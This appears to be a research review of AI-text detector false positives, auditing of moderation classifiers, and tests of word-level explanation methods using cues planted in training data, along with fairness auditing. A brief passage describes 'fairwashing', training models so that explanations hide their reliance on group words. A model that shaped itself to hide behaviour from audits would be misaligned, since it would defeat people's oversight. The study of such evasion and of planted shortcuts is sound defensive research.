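If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Language models often choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. People writing in a second language may also choose common words and simple constructions, and a detector that relies on perplexity can misclassify their writing as machine-generated. The 18 essays that all the detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

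The two sets of essays also differ in topic, purpose and the writers' ages, any of which could affect the scores. To test their explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices. The share flagged fell from 61 to 12 per cent when it made the TOEFL essays sound more like native speakers' writing, and rose from 5 to 57 per cent when it simplified the American essays. ChatGPT edited both sets, so its involvement alone can't explain the opposite results. Wording is the likelier cause, although the edits may have changed more than predictability.

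The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, later found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin was testing its own product, but text length could plausibly explain some of the disagreement.

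Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers and on versions of the same documents edited by native speakers, so they did not have to compare different writers. Both versions came from an editing company where one of the researchers works. On the unedited documents from before ChatGPT's release, false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Part of this range comes from using a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, because some might work better with a different one.

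Editing by native speakers lowered the false positive rate on non-native writing from 17 to 8 per cent for MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it from 25 to 32 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's word probabilities. If predictable non-native wording were the whole explanation for the false positives, both rates should have fallen. Park and colleagues suggest that correcting a text can make it more predictable. Their study confirms that style affects many detectors, but not always in the direction that Liang and colleagues' explanation implies. It included no documents originally written by native speakers, so it cannot measure the gap in false positive rates between native and non-native writers.

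The explanation may matter less for current commercial products. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, as neural networks trained on examples of human and AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages that the researchers treated as human-written, which is strong evidence against a high false positive rate on ordinary web pages. But the published figure doesn't separate native from non-native writers, and a trained classifier can still learn stylistic shortcuts.

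For many non-native writers, the bigger risk may now come from using AI to correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that detectors flagged 75 to 85 per cent of letters to a medical journal after AI polishing, regardless of the writers' language background. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that the same detectors had classified 97 to 100 per cent of the original letters as human.

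These flags may be correct, since AI did change the text. They become unfair when an institution allows language correction but treats a flag as proof that AI wrote the work. If non-native writers use AI to correct their language more often than native writers do, flags will then affect them more, even when the detector treats all polished texts alike. Du and Koga also warn that the study of letters used American affiliation to identify native speakers, although many researchers in the United States grew up speaking another language.

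### What query access leaves unknown

Queries can show that a word changes a score, but not how the model came to depend on that word. A classifier might penalise African American English because of its annotators' beliefs, the instructions they received or the comments they saw. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as relabelling the data or adding harmless examples. Jigsaw did not document Perspective's annotators well enough for outsiders to tell these causes apart. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call Perspective's biases "measurable but not explicable".

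Undocumented processing can also mislead an auditor. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An auditor who swapped an identity term past that limit would have found no change in the score and might have concluded that the service ignored the term.

Error rates on test data also do not show how much harm a service causes in use. Amazon's service flagged 7.5 per cent of the harmless comments in the balanced CivilComments sample and caught 91.9 per cent of the hateful ones, so about 92 per cent of its flags were correct. If only 2 per cent of the comments on a real site were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, only 20 per cent of its flags would be correct. An outsider usually does not know what share of a site's comments are hateful or what the site does with the scores.

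The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, but this does not require anyone to audit a particular classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note that this provision applies to Google as a platform but not to Jigsaw, so it does not cover Perspective.

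## Tests of word-level explanations on planted shortcuts

An auditor who finds suspicious errors may use word scores to look for the cause, as Hartmann and colleagues did for commercial moderation services. But different scoring methods can contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names would not know which score to believe.

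To test which explanation methods are faithful, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether each method gives the shortcut's words the highest scores. Human approval of the explanations cannot show this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a planted shortcut provides a known right answer, unlike words highlighted by human annotators.

### Six ways to score a word

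A neural text classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers. In the table below, xᵢ is the embedding of word i, f is the model's score for a label, and p is the label's probability. The gradient gᵢ has one entry for each number in xᵢ, and gᵢⱼ is the rate at which f changes with xᵢⱼ.

| Method | Score of word i | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | √(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²) | How strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word |
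| Gradient times input | Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ | A straight-line estimate of how far the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero |
| Integrated gradients | Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × (average gᵢⱼ between b and x) | A similar estimate that averages the gradient over steps from an uninformative baseline b to the real text x |
| Occlusion | p(text) − p(text without word i) | How far the probability falls when the word is missing |
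| LIME | wᵢ, where p ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ | The word's weight in a simple sum that imitates the model on copies of the text with random words missing (zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not) |
| Attention | exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d) | How much information one position in the text takes from the word |

The gradient and attention methods need access to the model's internals, but occlusion and LIME need only its outputs, so outside auditors can use them too.

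When a model is almost certain, even the word that made it certain can have a tiny gradient. In a classifier with two labels, the gradient of the probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Integrated gradients address this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline to the text. The path usually includes points where the model is still undecided, and the gradients there are larger.

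Attention weights require no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway. For each position, the model computes a query q, and for each word a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all lists of d numbers. It uses the query and keys to calculate each word's attention weight, then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A word with a large weight may still hardly affect the prediction if its value has little bearing on the label. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) caution against reading attention as a measure of what determined the output.

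Occlusion is the easiest method to work through by hand. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives "My gay neighbour is an idiot" a probability of 0.95, and deleting words has these (invented) effects:

| Deleted | Probability of "toxic" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| "neighbour" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "gay" | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "idiot" | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "gay" and "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The insult has the highest score, but deleting it still leaves "My gay neighbour is an" with a probability of 0.60. Deleting "gay" as well lowers this to 0.05. The identity term therefore adds 0.55 without the insult but only 0.15 with it, because the insult alone already produces a fairly high probability. An auditor who deleted only one word at a time would underestimate the shortcut.

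### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. SST-2 texts average 20 tokens, and IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. The researchers planted three kinds of cue, made of marker words that did not occur in the original data:

- One word: marker A means the first label and marker B the second.
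- Word in context: A and B have these meanings only if a third marker, C, is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means the first label, and B before A means the second.

They first copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the markers at random positions and set each label to match the markers, regardless of the text's content. These copies made each training set 20 per cent larger. For the two-word cues, they also put single markers into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one marker alone would not predict the label.

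Next, they trained models in pairs, one on the enlarged data and one of the same type on the original data. They tested both on texts that all contained the cue and were labelled by it. The models trained with the cue were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, which shows that they had learned it. The clean models scored 50 per cent, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary test data, the planted cue lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would not have revealed it.

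Finally, they ranked the words of each test text by score and counted how many of the cue's k words were among the top k:

precision@k = (1/N) Σₙ |top k words of text n ∩ cue words of text n| / k.

Here N is the number of texts, and k is 1 for the one-word cue and 2 for the others. A method that always finds exactly one word of a two-word cue scores 0.5.

### The best method depends on the model

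Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. They ran LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
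| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The L2 norm of the gradient found the planted words in BERT with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings, but in the LSTM its precision was close to 0.5 in six of the nine. Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

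Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of the gradient, as some earlier studies had done, instead of taking their norm lowered precision on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4, because positive and negative entries cancel in an average. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a norm of 4.2 but an average of zero.

Scores for integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the one-word cue in SST-2, a baseline of padding markers, which fill up short inputs, scored 0.79 on BERT, while a baseline of zeros scored 0.29. In IMDB, the order was reversed, with 0.28 for padding and 0.59 for zeros. Using 1,000 steps between baseline and text instead of 100 made little difference.

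LIME found the one-word cue in BERT's toxicity predictions 67 per cent of the time with 100 altered copies of each text, and 98 per cent of the time with 1,000. It usually did better when the researchers replaced words with the marker for unknown words rather than BERT's mask marker, perhaps because the mask marker never appears during fine-tuning.

### Why success with one word does not carry over to two

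Gradient times input had perfect precision for one-word cues in the LSTM, but only 0.35 for the word-in-context cue in IMDB. A one-word test checks whether a method can find a word that determines the label by itself. Neither word in a two-word cue does this, and the method has to identify both. One of them, marker C, appears equally often with both labels and only indicates that the rule applies.

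LIME has an additional difficulty because it describes the model as a sum of separate contributions, which cannot express "A counts only if C is present". It also has fewer useful examples to learn from. If each altered copy keeps a random half of the words, a pair of markers survives in only a quarter of the copies, compared with half for a single marker.

A precision of 0.5 can mean that a method reliably finds only half of the rule. For the word-in-context cue in the toxicity data, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.54 on the LSTM, but a reader would have had to read the top 26 words on average to find both markers. Half of a rule can be useless to a developer. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", but a highlighted "3" alone does not suggest a rating.

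### How planted cues differ from natural ones

These tests are easy for the explanations because the planted cues always indicated the correct label, occurred in about a sixth of the training examples, and used words with no other meaning. A natural cue such as "gay" or "never" indicates the correct label only some of the time and also contributes to the meaning of the text.

The testers also knew what the cue was and how many words to look for, and every test text contained the cue. Precision at k therefore doesn't measure false alarms. An explanation always ranks some word highest, even if the model uses no shortcut, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue has to decide whether that word is suspicious. Bastings and colleagues also used only one training run per setting and tested only two-label classification of English texts.

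Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a rarer and more natural cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They inserted actors' names into short excerpts from IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occurred in just 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, but when the "negative" actor replaced the original one in positive reviews, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 84 to 54 per cent. With names in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name appeared in 0.1 per cent of reviews and went with its usual label only 80 per cent of the time.

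Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether word scores were higher for the shortcut name than for a random name in the same review, which does measure the risk of false alarms for names. LIME and a new method the researchers designed both separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. The new method finds the attention components that push the output towards a label and traces their effect back to individual words. It processes each text once, whereas LIME needed 3,000 altered copies of each.

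The new method may also mislead when a model takes the whole sentence into account, because the evidence for a label can accumulate at the last token and the method might then highlight a full stop. The researchers tested it only on names, and they still knew where in the text to look.

### Current language models and the effect of deleting words

Huang and Chan compared scoring methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B without planting a cue. In such tests, researchers remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes, or keep mainly those words and measure how much of the original output remains.

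One common test of word-level explanations keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which favours methods that give every word a high score. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.2, the first keeps three times as many words, so the output may change less even if its ranking is worse. Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen to make the averages equal. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the high-scoring words were removed, but no method dominated when those words were kept. The tests had no planted cue, so they cannot establish whether a method would find a shortcut.

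All tests of this kind, like occlusion and LIME themselves, assume that the output changes because the model has lost the information in the missing words. But a model may also react to the damage. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this problem, known as missingness bias: a systematic shift towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. To measure it, they compare how often the model predicts each label c on damaged inputs, q(c), with how often it does so on intact ones, p(c):

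D = Σ_c q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c)).

If a model divides intact texts evenly between two labels but gives 90 per cent of damaged texts one label, D is 0.37. If the proportions stay the same, D is zero.

Deleting words can shift current models strongly toward one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI pairs, the share of pairs given the most frequent answer rose from 52 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 38 to 65 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek kept only 22 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. It kept 49 per cent when the researchers removed its constant preference for one answer by subtracting each answer's average score over all the pairs before choosing the highest. The two OLMo 3 models were less affected.

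The word ranking becomes unreliable when some deletions shift the model's output more than others for reasons unrelated to the label, for example because a sentence no longer makes sense without its subject. A shift of the same size for every deleted word would not change the ranking. Uneven shifts probably affect LIME more than occlusion, because LIME removes many words at once.

How a word is removed also matters, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word from a text before BERT processed it with masking the word's position afterwards. The two methods' effects on the predicted label's probability agreed only weakly. Before the masking, BERT had already mixed information about the word into the representations of its neighbours, but deletion also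 changes the positions of the remaining words.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs little computation and leaves the model unchanged. They adjust its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and vector b so that predictions on damaged inputs match those on intact ones as closely as possible. They report that this often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, including for Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions with words replaced by a placeholder. The correction requires the model's scores for each label, which some commercial services do not provide.

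The evidence that the correction also improves LIME and SHAP explanations comes from brain scans, not text. The measure D may count reasonable behaviour as bias, since choosing the more common label is the most accurate response to weak evidence.

### Cues that no single word carries

Several of the strongest cues in MNLI, such as word overlap, cannot appear in a list of word scores. In tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, the overlap cue that affected BERT most was the presence of more than two shared words, which occurs in 88.5 per cent of the training pairs. Highlighting the shared words would not show a reader that the repetition matters. Length is just as hard to show. If a model predicts "neutral" because the hypothesis is long, deleting any one word barely shortens it, so no word gets a high score.

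The absence of a word, such as a negation in the hypothesis, can also be a cue. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) examined a related problem in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using scores for internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of words. They tested the scores on pairs of texts with a known difference. The AUC was 0.79 for detecting sentiment they had added, but 0.52, close to chance, for sentiment they had deleted.

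#### Influential training examples

An alternative is to look for the training examples behind a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. It estimates how the prediction would change if a training example z counted slightly more. If L is the loss on the test text for the label the model predicted, ℓ(z) the loss on the training example and θ the parameters, the influence of z is

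I(z) = ∇_θ L · H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that the example made the model more confident in its prediction.

Influence estimates are mathematically guaranteed to be accurate only for models simpler than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested them on BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, removed the 10 per cent with the most positive influence on a prediction, and retrained it. Confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6 per cent on average, while removing a random 10 per cent had almost no effect. The method is slow, taking about ten minutes to calculate the influence of 10,000 examples on one prediction, even with most of BERT's layers frozen.

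BERT correctly predicted entailment for the HANS pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most influenced this prediction, such as "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", had little in common with it except that premise and hypothesis shared many words. This suggests that BERT may have been right because of the overlap rather than because it processed the passive correctly.

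To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the training examples,

overlap = a × influence² + b × influence + c.

The coefficient a is positive if overlap is high among the examples that most strongly support or oppose the prediction. It averaged 0.0033 on HANS, whether BERT predicted entailment or not, compared with 0.0007 on 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. BERT therefore seems to have detected the overlap even when its prediction did not follow the shortcut. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

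These results come from only 30 HANS pairs. Han and colleagues also warn that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. HANS pairs all have high overlap, so training pairs that resemble them for any reason are likely to have high overlap too.

#### Scoring the words of training examples

A list of influential examples leaves the reader to work out what they have in common, so in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) also scored the words inside those examples. They tested this on 100 IMDB reviews that contained a numerical rating. BERT used the ratings, since changing them to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones reversed 38 per cent of its predictions.

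Gradients alone ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 64 per cent of the reviews, and integrated gradients did so for 78 per cent. The combined methods ranged from 48 to 99 per cent, so combining did not always improve the result. Bastings and colleagues point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged their gradients, which works badly on BERT, so the comparison may underrate ordinary word scores.

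The combination has a clearer advantage for word overlap. For HANS examples that BERT wrongly labelled as entailment, the researchers checked whether the top-scoring word in the influential training pairs appeared in both sentences. It did in 38 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the variant, compared with 17 per cent for random scores.

The combination also suggested cues in a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language. Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33 per cent of the tweets that contained it, masking "!" in 8 per cent, and masking a random word in 2 per cent. An exclamation mark is a plausible shortcut. The result for "white" is harder to interpret, because "trash" was also on the list and "white trash" is an insult.

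Nine graduate students read explanations of ten of the model's mistakes at a time and tried to identify the words planted in the training reviews. They correctly named 3.7 per cent of the planted words when they saw influential examples alone, 31.6 per cent with integrated gradients and 47.0 per cent with the two combined. They knew the words were linked to a sentiment and could try their own inputs on the model. Most of those who saw only influential examples gave up early.

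#### Rules for the whole model

Word scores and influential examples explain one prediction at a time. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) instead search for rules that hold across a dataset. Their method, *DISCO*, collects frequent phrases from the training texts and keeps those that often occur with the same prediction by the model. It then moves each phrase into other contexts that the model scores as neutral. If the average probability of the associated label stays above 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. For a BERT model trained on film reviews, this reduced 350 frequent phrases to 154 rules, including one that links "because he's" to negative reviews.

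Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO by planting four-word phrases at the start of texts, such as "one two three four" for true answers and "ten nine eight seven" for false ones. When the phrases occurred in 80 per cent of the training texts and went with the same label 90 per cent of the time, DISCO found all of them in three of four datasets but missed some in SST-2. Its success depended more on how consistently a phrase went with one label than on how common the phrase was. Even at the lower frequency tested, the phrases appeared in 20 per cent of texts, far more often than the actors' names that misled GPT-2.

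Moving phrases around can produce nonsense, such as "this part 't seem to breathtaking", so the model may again be reacting to damaged text. The experiments also covered only unbroken phrases, which cannot represent shortcuts based on overlap or length. DISCO does not separate shortcuts from good reasons either. It could make "the best movie" a rule for positive reviews, just as it made "because he's" a rule for negative ones. Zhang and colleagues asked four machine learning developers to make that distinction. The developers agreed completely about the rules from one reading dataset, but their agreement on the LSTM's rules for SST-2 was slightly worse than chance, mainly because some rules were as short as "n't".

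## Whether word-level explanations reveal demographic bias

A method that reliably finds planted markers could still miss a classifier's bias against a group, because an identity term may shift a toxicity score by only a few points.

In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues searched an archive of language-processing research for studies that used explanations to investigate social bias. They found only a handful, nearly all about hate speech. Most showed word scores for a few examples without measuring how often the scores were right. In the more recent *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Dhara and Sheth also relied on selected examples. They compared two scoring methods on comments from CivilComments but did not measure whether their classifier treated any group worse.

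*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic test of whether word-level explanations reveal demographic bias. It found that word scores can pick out biased predictions but cannot identify the fairest of several models. It also found that penalising high scores during training often makes a model fairer.

### Individual unfairness and reliance

Wang and colleagues measured bias mainly by individual unfairness, which is how far a prediction changes when the comment names a different group. If x is the original comment and x′ is the same comment with, for example, "Black" changed to "white", then

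u(x) = 100 × |p(toxic | x) − p(toxic | x′)|.

If the swap lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.22, the individual unfairness is 8 percentage points. The researchers compared this with the model's apparent reliance on the group, measured by the size of the score an explanation gives to the words naming that group. They call the correlation between these two measures across a model's predictions the fairness correlation. An explanation method with a high fairness correlation tends to give group words larger scores in the predictions that a swap would change most.

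A classifier can rely on demographic words without treating groups unequally, so high importance scores for those words don't establish unfairness, even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a classifier treats "Black" and "white" as equally strong signs of toxicity. Deleting either word lowers the predicted probability of toxicity, so both get high scores, but swapping one for the other doesn't change the prediction.

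The study covered two fine-tuned classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and three prompted language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It used comments about race, gender and religion from two datasets, CivilComments and the dataset from Jigsaw's 2019 competition. Both come from the Civil Comments platform, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it may seem. The researchers kept only comments that name a single group and removed those that refer to the group with an insult.

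### Which scores flag biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested sixteen variants of word scores, many of them versions of the attention, gradient and occlusion methods that Bastings and colleagues had tried on planted cues. The variants included attention rollout and attention flow, which combine attention weights across a model's layers; DeepLift, which compares the model's internal activity on a text with its activity on a baseline input; and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers, was available only for BERT and RoBERTa. Progressive inference, which uses the predictions a model would make partway through a text, was available only for the language models.

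The table gives the fairness correlations for race in CivilComments.

| Word score | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
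| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DeepLift, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift, averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – |
| Progressive inference | – | 0.03 |

Occlusion and the L2-based scores worked best across models and kinds of bias. Attention weights were among the best methods for BERT but had little value for Qwen3-4B. Averaging the entries of a gradient instead of taking their norm removed most of the useful information, as it had in the tests with planted cues.

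Even the best scores were imprecise. A correlation of 0.66 means reliance accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in individual unfairness, and a correlation of 0.32 means about 10 per cent. The scores are therefore better suited to choosing which of a language model's predictions to check than to deciding whether a particular prediction is biased.

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it finds bias. They used the two usual tests of faithfulness, masking either the highest-scoring words or all the others. DecompX did best on both tests for BERT, yet its fairness correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for attention weights, which did much worse on both. The researchers point out that the faithfulness tests cover every word in a text, while the fairness correlation covers only the words that name a group. Masking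 a word also differs from replacing it with the name of another group.

The main pattern also appeared in a smaller test where two language models classified the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that mention men or women. Occlusion and L2-based scores again did well.

#### A small test with people

The fairness correlation uses word scores as input to an automatic check. To test whether people could use the scores too, Wang and colleagues showed annotators 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly, each with word scores from three methods. For each method, the annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers then correlated these ratings with individual unfairness.

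| Word score shown | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The annotators found the L2 version of gradient times input the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them recognise bias. Four of the six annotators said they preferred scores that showed how much a word mattered but not which label it supported. With 48 comments and six people, the smaller differences between methods could easily be due to chance. The annotators also knew which kind of bias to look for.

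### Choosing the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a classifier might want the one that relies least on group words. To test this idea, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each fine-tuned classifier and four of each language model. Most versions used a method to reduce bias, such as rebalancing the training data or telling a language model to avoid stereotypes.

They calculated each version's average reliance on group words in a validation set, usually of 200 or 500 comments, and used it to predict which versions would have the lowest average individual unfairness on the test set. For comparison, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the validation set, which they measured directly by swapping the groups.

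None of the explanation methods consistently matched the direct measurement. Some did well in particular cases, such as the gradient norm for race and religion in BERT, but a developer would not know in advance which method to trust. For the language models, the direct measurement ranked the versions correctly. This result is less impressive because there were only four versions to rank, but the explanation methods were also tested on only four.

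The explanations also take more compute than a swap test, which needs only one extra run of the model for each alternative group. For Qwen3-4B, calculating gradients took 0.24 seconds per comment. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds because it runs the model again for each deleted word.

Word scores can show which of a model's predictions are most unfair but still mislead when used to compare models, because their scale may differ from one model to another. Suppose swapping the group mentioned in a comment changes three of model A's predictions by 1, 3 and 5 points, and the group words in those comments have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In model B, the changes are 2, 6 and 10 points and the scores are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The scores rank the predictions correctly within each model. But A's average score is twice B's (0.3 against 0.15), although its average unfairness is half as large (3 points against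 6). Wang and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiment, because methods for reducing bias can also change how an explanation distributes its scores.

Neither word scores nor direct measurements on the validation set did better than chance at predicting which versions would have the smallest differences in accuracy or error rates between groups. One possible reason is that the differences vary too much from one sample of comments to another.

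*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) found that fairer models do not necessarily have better explanations. The researchers trained RoBERTa to predict medical occupations from biographies and, from court cases, which human rights article a state had violated. They trained some versions with methods for improving fairness and others with methods for improving explanations. Across both tasks, how evenly a model performed for different groups was unrelated to how faithful its explanations were or how closely they matched human ones. The study did not test whether word scores reveal unfairness, but it gives developers another reason not to judge a model's fairness by the quality of its explanations.

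### Penalising reliance during training

Developers can also use word scores to change a model. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss,

L = L_task + α L_reliance,

where L_reliance is the average score of the group words and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tried several values of α and chose the one that gave the best balance between accuracy and a particular measure of fairness on the validation set.

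The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed. Other measures improved in some settings but not all. For example, these are the results for race when the penalty used one version of integrated gradients on BERT:

| Measure used to choose α | Without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in toxic comments missed | 8.9 | 2.1 | 78.0% |
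| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 | 78.4% |
| Gap in harmless comments flagged | 1.0 | 3.3 | 78.6% |

Accuracy without the penalty was 79.0 per cent. The penalty greatly reduced the gap in missed abuse with little loss of accuracy, but the gap in false positives grew even when the researchers chose α to keep that gap small.

Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further. It fell to 0.001 points with gender- or race-swapped copies of the comments and one version of gradient times input. The published comparison gives no accuracy for these combinations. Such a low figure should be reported alongside the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of zero.

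A penalty on word scores might hide a bias from later audits instead of removing it. Developers can train models so that explanations understate how much the models rely on a group, a practice that Balkır and colleagues call "fairwashing". Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the fairness correlations for versions of BERT they had trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most L2-based scores remained informative. Attention scores became much less informative, especially when the penalty used attention, and integrated gradients became somewhat less informative after gradient-based penalties. These results are reassuring about developers who use the penalty in good faith, but the researchers warn that the results may not hold against deliberate manipulation.

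### Language models as judges of bias

An auditor could instead ask a language model whether a prediction is biased. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with word scores on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI. In one test, they asked the judge to answer yes or no to whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced the prediction. In another, they asked it to name the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and flagged the prediction if any of the five named a racial group. For the word-score method, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms for the group words.

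| Method | Predictions flagged | Mean unfairness if flagged | Mean unfairness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |

The half of the predictions flagged by the gradient scores contained about 98 per cent of the total individual unfairness, so an auditor could largely ignore the other half. Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers were misleading, since the 86 predictions it flagged were much less unfair than the rest. All 86 were predictions of "toxic". Perhaps those comments were so abusive that the model would have called them toxic whichever group they mentioned.

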